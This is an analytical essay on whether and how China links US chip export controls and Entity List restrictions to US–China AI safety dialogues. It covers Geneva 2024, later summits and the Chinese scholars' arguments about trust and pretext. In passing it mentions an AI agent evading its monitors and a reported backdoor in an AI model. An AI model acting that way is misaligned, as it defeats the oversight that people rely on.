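# AI safety cooperation and US chip controls in Chinese diplomatic messaging

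## Chip controls, blacklists and the places where AI safety is discussed

China and Western countries cooperate on AI safety by exchanging information, and occasionally agreeing on common rules, about the dangers of advanced AI. These dangers include criminals using powerful models for cyberattacks, accidents in military systems, and people losing control of AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that such models run on. It has also put many Chinese companies and research bodies on a trade blacklist. Chinese officials and scholars often raise these measures in discussions of AI safety, and many describe them as an obstacle to cooperation.

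### How the chip controls work

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers. Nearly all of that work consists of simple multiplications that a chip can do at the same time, and graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, do this far faster than ordinary processors. This processing power is called compute. A laboratory with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments. Safety researchers also need it to test what a model can do and how it fails, which is one reason chip controls come up in discussions of AI safety.

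Washington restricts chip exports to all of China, not only to its army. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an early analysis of the controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains why. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to give the army access to the best commercial AI, so a rule aimed only at military buyers would be ineffective.

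The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It keeps a list of controlled goods, and exporters must apply for a licence to send them to China. Depending on the review policy, officials either start from refusal ("presumption of denial") or weigh each application ("case-by-case review"). Two chips can therefore both need a licence but have very different chances of approval.

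The Bureau decides which chips to control mainly by measuring their performance. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip carries out per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area. Companies design chips to fall below the thresholds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the first rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the speed of the links between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A year later the Bureau changed its measures to cover those versions too, and Nvidia introduced the weaker H20.

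The United States has also loosened some controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips, including Nvidia's H200, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a processing score under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. More powerful chips stay under the presumption of denial.

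A licence does not guarantee a sale. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an essay from late May, cites a report that Washington had approved around ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 H200s each. Nvidia had not delivered any. Trump said the Chinese had chosen not to buy, while the essay attributes this to the American terms.

The rule includes memory bandwidth because a fast processor is of little use while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, addresses that problem. The Bureau put China-wide controls on it in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts regard it as the chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In 2025, Beijing was reportedly pressing Washington to relax the controls.

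The controls also cover chipmaking tools, since a country that cannot buy chips will try to make them. The most important tools are lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with ultraviolet light. American firms do not dominate that business, so Washington has worked with the Netherlands and Japan on controls, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. US rules also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

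A company can also use a chip without importing it, by renting time on one in another country's data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this a "path of least resistance" for buyers whom the controls shut out. The Bureau restricted the practice in November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 570 chips at the 21,000 ceiling, a small cluster by industry standards. Direct sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Dubai also need a licence, as sales to its parent do. This requirement dates from 2023, and the Bureau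 restated it in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

The controls make advanced compute scarcer and more expensive in China but do not cut it off. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes Chinese developers using large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well beyond the 14/16-nanometre limit the controls were meant to enforce.

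The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports by recipient instead of by product. It names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the department considers involved, or likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, and anyone sending them controlled American items needs a licence. Huawei is the best-known entry, but the list also includes AI research institutes, which affects the dialogues their scientists attend.

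### Where the two sides talk

Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, and Track II talks are between experts with no official authority. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, with officials usually attending in a private capacity so that what they say doesn't bind their ministries.

Governments discuss AI at the United Nations and at the international AI summits that Britain started in 2023, but the channel between Beijing and Washington matters most for chips. It opened in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed, and resumed, unusually, at trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026. There the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and his team also discussed AI with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, and their team. Within the week Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had agreed to a standing dialogue on AI's risks and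 benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

The officials who negotiate tariffs now also discuss AI risk. Bessent's department, the Treasury, helps shape chip policy too. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule on rented computing in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The announcement came four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. An official who wants to keep AI safety separate from the chip dispute has to do so within a single delegation, where the same person sometimes handles both issues.

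The unofficial dialogues began before the government channel and include a wider range of people. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists from China and the West. Another series, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, has dealt with AI in national security. Participants can float ideas that officials could not, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. The Chinese state press still takes an interest in such discussions. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), for example, came from a Brookings discussion that October.

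Some meetings do not fit neatly into any of the three types. In October 2026 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, received John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes Wang as saying that the two countries should "not only guard against risks but also engage in cooperation". His guests could not make agreements on Washington's behalf, but he presumably wanted them to carry the message home.

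### Who speaks for China

The Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry matter most. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the state on diplomacy, including AI governance, and Wang's words carry extra weight because he also sits on the Communist Party's Political Bureau. The Commerce Ministry handles trade, including export controls, and began to speak about AI talks once these moved under the trade negotiators. Its spokesperson He Yadong described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Other governments can quote either ministry's stated position back to Beijing, which makes it harder for Beijing to drop.

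The scholars have less authority and more freedom. Three institutions recur:

- Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) works on security policy and is a regular partner in unofficial dialogues. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister.
- Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, in Shanghai, studies AI rules and China–US technology relations.
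- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks. Western analysts widely describe it as attached to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

The Chinese experts and institutes cited here do not make policy. In a round-up of Chinese commentary on the May 2026 summit, the newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* warns that such views "do not reflect official government policy", though they "help shape the domestic debate". The pieces it summarises also differ in their messages. Xiao Qian of CISS thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and wanted narrow technical exchanges, for example on methods for evaluating AI safety. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, insisted on reciprocity and opposed China being "folded passively"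 into frameworks that Washington alone defines. CICIR's essay focused on loss of control over AI and argued that only China and the United States can lead a global response.

Eleven days after Cai's article, her centre published the essay with the H200 figures, in which three research assistants called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI dialogue. That is a much harder line on chips than anything in the newsletter's summary of Cai. It would be a mistake to report this as Beijing's position, or even as the centre's settled view, because nobody in government has to stand by it.

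Chinese scholars' articles are good evidence of how people in Beijing and Shanghai think about chips and safety, but a poor guide to what China will do. The scholars work at state universities and institutes, where publishing an argument at odds with official policy would be risky, so their writing shows roughly what the authorities tolerate. Some of them also advise officials and attend the unofficial dialogues, so their published arguments can be raised in meetings. They also give reasons for their positions, which ministries seldom do.

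### How to read a readout

After a meeting, each government publishes its own summary, called a readout. China's is often a Xinhua report. Each government chooses what to include, so a readout shows what that government wants others to believe it said.

The Chinese account of the New York talks is typical. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua text, describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Diplomats usually take "candid" to mean that the two sides disagreed. The text then cites the principles of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation", which the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson repeated almost word for word four days later. Stock phrases like these carry little information unless the wording changes. The text covers AI in a single closing sentence, which reports that a discussion took place but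 not what was discussed.

The two sides' accounts of the same meetings differ. After Xi's September visit, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's report of the visit uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ more subtly. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This aim is broader and does not mention the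 military, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's call, not as an agreement.

A complaint about chip controls in a readout is good evidence that a government wanted it on record, but the absence of one shows little about what anyone said in the room. He Yadong's list of the topics in New York, as Global Times printed it, covers tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council but not chip controls, which may still have come up. After the May summit, Greer said that chip controls were "not a major topic", while Trump said first that the subject had not come up and then that it had. Xinhua reported that in Shenzhen Xi asked both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade, which could include chips, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was still open.

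When Chinese officials and scholars raise chip controls in talks about AI safety, they may be objecting while continuing to talk, or they may be withholding cooperation until Washington eases the controls. They can use nearly the same words in either case, so distinguishing the two depends as much on what China did next as on what its representatives said.

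## Protest, obstacle, condition or exchange: what "linking" can mean

Commentators often say that Beijing "links" chip controls with AI safety. After the first official US–China talks on AI, in May 2024, the writer of Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, thought China "might be linking" AI governance with American pressure on its AI industry. The verb can cover anything from a grumble to an ultimatum, so it helps to have narrower terms:

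- A protest is an objection to the controls that officials state in a meeting or a readout while the talks go on. One line in a readout is enough to show it, provided the talks did go on.
- An obstacle claim is the claim that the controls make safety cooperation harder or shallower. A quotation shows that somebody made the claim. To show that it is true, one would need evidence that cooperation would have gone further without the controls.
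- A condition is a refusal to cooperate on safety until Washington eases the controls. The evidence would be a cancelled meeting or a rejected proposal, with officials giving the controls as their reason.
- An exchange, or "chips for safety", is an easing of chip controls in return for commitments on AI safety. The evidence would be an offer or agreement that spells out both halves.

A speaker can easily move from one form to another. A Chinese diplomat who remarks that it is hard to cooperate on safety with a country that blocks China's access to chips is making an obstacle claim. The claim becomes a condition if his ministry then declines the next meeting until the controls ease. If he adds what China would do on safety in return for looser controls, he is proposing an exchange. A demand for looser controls that offers no safety commitment is only half an exchange.

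A condition ("nothing unless you ease the controls") and an exchange ("something if you do") look similar in writing, but if Washington refuses, cooperation stops under a condition, while a failed exchange can leave the talks where they were. Washington could also make the offer. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, thinks it should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact, according to the news site Domino Theory.

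### The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023, at Woodside near San Francisco, that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side met in Geneva six months later and talked for seven hours.

Washington tried to keep chips off the agenda. On the eve of the Geneva meeting, a senior American official told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Martina and Hunnicutt, in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The official also ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research. But in April a commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, had already predicted that China would want to complain about export controls, and the United States about AI's role in human rights abuses.

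Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. It also included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the American readout, Watson (2024), *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*. The Commerce Department runs the export controls but also housed the new US AI Safety Institute, so we can't infer from its presence whether Washington expected to discuss chips.

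Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the state economic planner, the internet regulator and the office of the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission. Yang's department published the Chinese readout on its WeChat account, and Geopolitechs translated it in full.

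| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth", professional and constructive |
| Risk | AI must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" for its benefits to arrive | AI brings opportunities and also risks |
| Global rules | Build "global consensus"; no mention of the United Nations | The United Nations leads; a widely accepted framework and standards follow |
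| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | "stern stance" on US "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
| What next | Keep lines of communication open while managing competition | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government stated its complaint in one sentence of a mostly polite text and did not explain it. Watson did not elaborate on the misuse she had in mind (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The Chinese readout does not contain the word "chips". *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, takes the phrase "restrictions and pressure" as a clear reference to the Commerce Department's export controls. The phrase probably covered more, since Biden had also signed an order in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

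The wording deserves little weight. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), carried on the Chinese government's English website, has "solemn position" and "restrictions and repression" where the other translation has "stern stance" and "restrictions and pressure". Both versions presumably render the same stock phrases, which Chinese diplomats use in many disputes. An argument based on the word "stern" or "repression" may therefore rest on a translator's choice.

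### Why the Chinese side raised the controls

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, gives the account of the meeting least flattering to Beijing. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that Washington sent leading technical experts who set out the areas of greatest shared risk, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that the Chinese government treats safety dialogues as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up, and he wants narrow talks backed by tighter controls. Singer (2026), who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment and convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, describes the meeting in much the same way but thought 2026 was a much better time than 2024 to start the conversation.

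Four people who were in the room support the outline of this account. They told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

McGuire's contrast between experts and diplomats is too simple, though. He is right that a diplomat led the Chinese side, since Yang's job was relations with North America. But according to both governments' readouts, four Chinese agencies responsible for technology or industry also attended, including the regulator that writes China's rules on generative AI. The officials they sent may not have been specialists, or may have said little. A White House security official and a State Department envoy led the American side.

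The rival reading also starts from the fact that Yang's department led in Geneva, rather than the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which handles global AI negotiations. Geopolitechs concluded in 2024 that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of managing relations with Washington, much as it had seen climate talks, and put AI safety second. Two years later, its *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* repeated the point, calling the dialogue a "cooperation pillar" within the broader relationship. On this view, the main purpose was to hold the meeting. A department responsible for the whole relationship will also raise grievances from across that relationship, and in 2024 chip controls were among the biggest.

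In both accounts, Chinese diplomats complain about American restrictions, but the accounts differ over why. Much of the later evidence fits either one. A government that wanted stable relations would keep the channel open after Washington refused to discuss the controls, but so would one that hoped to obtain technology through it. McGuire himself says that Beijing has long sought an AI dialogue.

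China's requests would be a better test. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that Chinese representatives sought to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfer and proposed that the two countries consider joint AI research projects. If so, McGuire's reading is somewhat stronger, because joint research would have brought Chinese scientists closer to American technology. The article cites no one for the claim, but the claim fits the briefing on the eve of the talks, when the American official ruled out this kind of collaboration.

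Another possible explanation is that the Chinese officials did not find the American agenda very interesting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they regarded losing control of AI as somewhat abstract and of limited relevance to how China was using the technology. Geopolitechs reported at the time that some Chinese experts also thought their country was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to watermark AI output and pass safety evaluations while Congress had passed no comparable law. Officials who think this way have little to gain from a long session on losing control of AI, so the chip controls are an obvious thing to talk about instead, and loosening them would not have made the officials more interested in AI safety.

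Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts Beijing's professed lack of interest in human-level AI. He told the newspaper that Chinese technologists follow the American laboratories closely and that several have complained publicly that a shortage of compute holds them back. If he is right, the officials' indifference may have been partly a negotiating position.

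### Which of the four Geneva was

Geneva was a protest. The Chinese government published its objection, attendees confirm that export controls came up, and the talks went on.

The obstacle claim does not appear in the readout, but the state press made it within a day. The subheading of Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) attributes to experts the view that "US hegemony undermines bilateral, global efforts". The newspaper published a commentary that evening, *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024). The diplomats may have argued this during the talks, but the public record shows them only objecting to the restrictions.

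China's conduct at the Geneva talks does not meet the definition of a condition. The Chinese delegation stayed for the day and reaffirmed the presidents' agreement to hold such talks. China Daily (2024) reported that Wang Yi and Sullivan agreed in late August to a second round "at an appropriate time". In November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Washington had not relaxed its chip controls before either step.

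The second round did not take place before Biden left office, and the dialogue then lapsed. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue it and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". He has his own record to defend, but by his account Washington let the dialogue lapse.

The public evidence shows at most half of an exchange. Singer calls such a bargain "chips for safety" and writes that the idea was rejected in 2024. The American refusal to negotiate over technology protection would have ruled it out before talks began. China-US Focus reports that the Chinese side asked for looser limits, but does not describe any safety commitment that Beijing offered in return. The joint research projects were more a second request than a concession.

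### The memory-chip request of 2025

Chinese officials have tried to bargain over chip controls elsewhere, in trade talks. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted Washington to relax its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Chinese officials had told experts in Washington this, according to Shah's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal*, a Reuters summary of the story. Vice-premier He Lifeng's team had also raised the issue in some of the talks, according to UNN's *China wants the US to ease export controls on chips*. The two governments were days away from a 12 August deadline, when high tariffs were due to return unless they reached a deal or extended the truce.

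The motive was industrial, since the memory controls were holding back Huawei's AI chips. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) repeats one insider's description of relaxing them as "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". That same weekend, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said Nvidia's H20 processor was neither advanced nor safe. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July over possible "backdoors" in the chip, which the company denied building. Beijing seems to have cared more about getting the memory its own chipmakers lacked than about buying the H20.

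This is an exchange, since Beijing wanted looser chip controls as part of a wider trade bargain, but AI safety does not come up in any of these reports. "Chips for tariffs" would be a fairer label, though the reports don't specify what China would have given for the memory chips in particular. They also rely on unnamed sources. The US Treasury declined to comment, and neither the White House nor China's Foreign Ministry immediately responded to Reuters.

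When Chinese officials wanted a particular control eased, they raised it in the tariff negotiations, where both sides had something to trade. The diplomats and technology officials in Geneva had much less to bargain with. The two channels have been less separate since the trade negotiators took on the AI dialogue in 2026.

### The suspended arms control talks of 2024

The best comparison for linking as a condition comes from a different dialogue. China and the United States held consultations on arms control and non-proliferation in Washington in November 2023, and the Americans wanted another round. On 17 July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about American complaints that Beijing was refusing to hold one.

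Lin replied that continued US arms sales to Taiwan had seriously compromised the political atmosphere and that China had therefore decided to "hold off" on a new round (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He added that the responsibility lay fully with Washington, which "must respect China's core interests and create necessary conditions for dialogue and exchange". With Taiwan arms sales in place of chip controls, this fits the definition closely, because Beijing refused to talk, gave the reason, and indicated what would have to change, though only in general terms.

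Washington had announced the arms sales to Taiwan in June. They covered $300 million in F-16 parts and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking, according to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). The State Department's spokesperson replied to Lin the same day that Beijing's decision "undermines strategic stability".

At Lin's briefing, Bloomberg's reporter also asked about American plans to press Japan and the Netherlands into stricter limits on the chip trade with China. Lin accused the United States of "malicious attempts to block and suppress China's semiconductor industry" and said that China firmly opposed them, but he announced no countermeasure. At the same press conference, the ministry announced reciprocal restrictions in response to American visa restrictions on Chinese officials, and suspended talks in response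 to the dispute over Taiwan.

Six weeks later Wang agreed with Sullivan to hold the second round of AI talks. The Chinese government had frozen one dialogue over Taiwan while agreeing to continue another despite the chip controls, and the same ministry spoke for it on both. This is probably because Beijing counts Taiwan among its "core interests", its term for matters on which it will not compromise. Lin did not use that language about semiconductors. The Taiwan freeze shows that the Chinese government knows how to announce that talks are conditional, and it could do the same if it wanted to make AI safety talks conditional on chips.

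Even an announced condition can be partly a pretext. McGuire describes China's long reluctance to accept substantive arms control with Washington, so Beijing may have welcomed a reason to avoid the second round. A halt in arms sales might not have brought the Chinese negotiators back.

### What closed doors hide

Neither government has published minutes of the Geneva meeting, and accounts of it are hard to reconcile. Attendees recall that the Chinese side turned quickly to export controls. Yet The Japan Times reported nine days after the meeting that officials from both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent nightmares such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Both accounts could be true if the Chinese officials took nuclear accidents seriously but considered runaway AI an academic question. It is still unknown how much of the seven-hour meeting was about chips.

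The most detailed recollections also date from two years after the event, when the four attendees spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The story does not identify their governments, but its description of American hopes "abruptly dashed" suggests that they were Americans. The main evidence for the Chinese view of the complaint is still one sentence in a readout.

A government can also impose a condition without announcing it. Lin explained China's silence on arms control only after American officials had complained about it for weeks, and he did so because a reporter asked. If Chinese officials had delayed the second AI round in the autumn of 2024 because of chips, outsiders would have seen only two governments failing to set a date. The approaching American election was enough to explain a delay. The two countries also lacked the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop and carry out agreements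 on AI, a problem that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described in 2026. No public evidence points to a hidden condition, but the public record could look much the same if there had been one.

A private offer to exchange AI safety cooperation for chips would leave even less evidence, since both governments would have reason to deny it. Washington had told the press that its technology controls were not negotiable, and Beijing presents AI safety as a common interest of humanity and would not want to appear to be bargaining with it.

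## The argument that chip controls obstruct safety cooperation, premise by premise

China's ministries mostly assert that American restrictions obstruct cooperation on AI and leave the explanation to scholars and envoys. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, gave one of the bluntest explanations after speaking at an event alongside the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) wrote that the United States had tried for years to block China's technological progress, "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". Her views matter more than those of most retired officials because Singer names her among the key figures in China's AI Safety and Development Association, which Fu describes as the equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes.

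Fu does not mention chips. She calls geopolitical interference a third kind of AI safety concern, alongside the risks of today's applications and those of future systems. It takes some assembly to get from there to an argument about chip controls, and no single author does the whole job. Xiao Qian and her colleague Sun Chenghao at Tsinghua's CISS, Cai Cuihong at Fudan, and Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, discuss other parts of the problem. The strongest argument one can build from their work has four premises:

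- **Trust.** A state will not share safety information with another state that is trying to hold it back.
- **Pretext.** Washington defends the chip controls in the name of security, so Chinese officials suspect the same motive when Washington talks about AI safety.
- **Resources.** Developers who are short of chips spend what they have on catching up, and safety work loses out.
- **Fairness.** If both sides accept limits while one of them is behind, that side stays behind.

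The argument has a modest conclusion, that the controls make safety cooperation shallower, and a stronger one, that China should not cooperate on safety at all until the controls end.

### Trust

In Western thinking about security, states build trust step by step, through rules and openness. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Chinese diplomats more often see trust as "a precondition for cooperation". Officials who think this way ask whether each proposal helps the other side. When distrust is deep, they expect the risks of cooperating on a sensitive technology to outweigh the benefits.

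Safety information is awkward to share with a rival because much of it is also information about capabilities. A laboratory that reports that its model can help a novice make a pathogen reveals how much biology the model knows, and one that reports that an agent evaded its monitors reveals a weakness. A Chinese official who believes that Washington is looking for more to restrict would expect such reports to reach the people who write export rules.

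Some Americans have given him grounds for thinking so. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials have argued for the talks on the grounds that these offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable argument to make in Washington, but a Chinese delegate who read it would probably say less in the talks.

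The Cold War is a counterexample. From about 1950 the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic goods, including computers, to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, which lasted until 1994. During that period Washington and Moscow set up a hotline (1963), agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea (1972) and agreed to open centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks (1987). In 1987 American politicians were furious that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviets machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, but the two governments still signed a treaty that December abolishing a whole class of missiles.

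A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the closest parallel to what Chinese and American officials are now discussing for AI. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. Neither had to trust the other much, since both benefited from the warnings and the warnings revealed little about how the weapons worked.

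A defender of the trust premise could reasonably reply that the Soviet Union needed less trust than China does. By the 1970s it had rough nuclear parity with the United States, and each side could count the other's missile silos from space. Satellites cannot show what an AI model is capable of, and Xiao similarly argues that AI's opacity makes intentions hard to verify. CoCom also predated the agreements, so Soviet negotiators were not losing access they had recently had, whereas Chinese researchers were. Xiao recalls a decade in which Chinese and American researchers attended the same conferences and companies worked together in a fairly open market.

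The Cold War record also gives less support to deeper cooperation between rivals. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, the American technology-policy analyst Daniel Castro (2025) says that American and Soviet laboratories worked together during the Cold War on reactor safety and on securing nuclear material. But most of this work came at the very end of the Cold War or afterwards, and scientists worked together closely only once the hostility was fading. The two governments agreed to cooperate on reactor safety in 1988, two years after Chernobyl, and the best-known laboratory programme on nuclear material began in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

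The trust premise therefore explains why Chinese and American laboratories do not swap test results on their most dangerous models, but not why two governments would be unable to warn each other of an accident. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly argues in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) that reducing shared risks does not require broad trust. Xiao also says the purpose of the limited cooperation she recommends is "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation".

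### Pretext

Xi Jinping objected to the "overstretching" of national security in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), a regular Chinese complaint about the chip controls and much else. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) applies the complaint to AI safety, arguing that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of talent. More concretely, she worries that safety evaluation could become a pretext for "intrusive audits" of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data or engineering.

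Washington said it was restricting chips for security, but Chinese officials concluded that it wanted to slow China down. So when American officials ask how Chinese laboratories test their models, Chinese officials wonder why they want to know. According to Xiao, many in China believe the whole security narrative reflects an intention to contain the country.

The analogy is easier to draw in Chinese, which uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Xiao's September 2026 article in *Foreign Policy* refers to "AI safety and security", while the Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao 2026), uses *anquan* for both. The same word appears in the Chinese name of her security-studies centre. An American diplomat can tell his counterparts that export controls are about security and the dialogue is about safety, but an interpreter will have trouble conveying the distinction in Chinese.

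American policy has also made the security rationale look negotiable. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 requires sellers to give the US government a share of the revenue, according to Fudan University's essay on the May summit, written by three research assistants. An official in Beijing could fairly ask how giving Washington a share of the revenue makes the sales less dangerous. Washington would presumably answer that the H200 is no longer the best chip and that the most powerful ones remain off limits. That is true, but it doesn't explain the revenue condition, which has nothing to do with the danger.

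But a bad motive for raising a risk, such as a model's ability to help a terrorist, does not make the risk any smaller. Chinese leaders evidently agree. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Xi devoted one of four main points in the same Shanghai speech to AI safety and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Chinese leaders distrust requests that a foreign government makes in the name of safety, but they do not consider safety itself a foreign invention.

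Beijing's own security claims invite the same suspicion from Washington. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported a backdoor in Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba then barred its staff from using the model. She discusses this alongside American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, and calls the pattern of reciprocal actions "worrying". Each government is convinced that the other is using security as a pretext, and each has some evidence.

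The pretext premise does not need the suspicion to be correct, because an official who wrongly believes that a safety proposal is a trap will still turn it down. But this weakens the case against the chip controls in particular. Xiao's list covers robots, inverters, possible sanctions on Chinese AI companies and possible reviews of Chinese models. If Washington lifted every chip control and kept the rest, an official would still have many reasons to be suspicious.

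Cai proposes a reciprocal arrangement that does not depend on the controls. The two countries would exchange testing methods, agree on compatible formats and use the same terms for risks, but neither would inspect the other's weights or treat its own results as the world's standard. An American proposal that applied equally to OpenAI and DeepSeek would be much harder to dismiss as a pretext. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, asks Washington to change its attitude, warning that treating China only as a strategic rival will leave it less room for practical cooperation on shared risks.

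### Scarce compute

None of these writers explicitly says that a chip shortage is limiting safety work, so the resources premise has to rest on other evidence. Cai comes closest. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, she calls advanced chips China's most conspicuous bottleneck and says the shortage includes manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory, packaging and software. The rest of the argument would be that a company with too few chips must choose between training its next model and studying the safety of its last one, and that only training helps it catch up.

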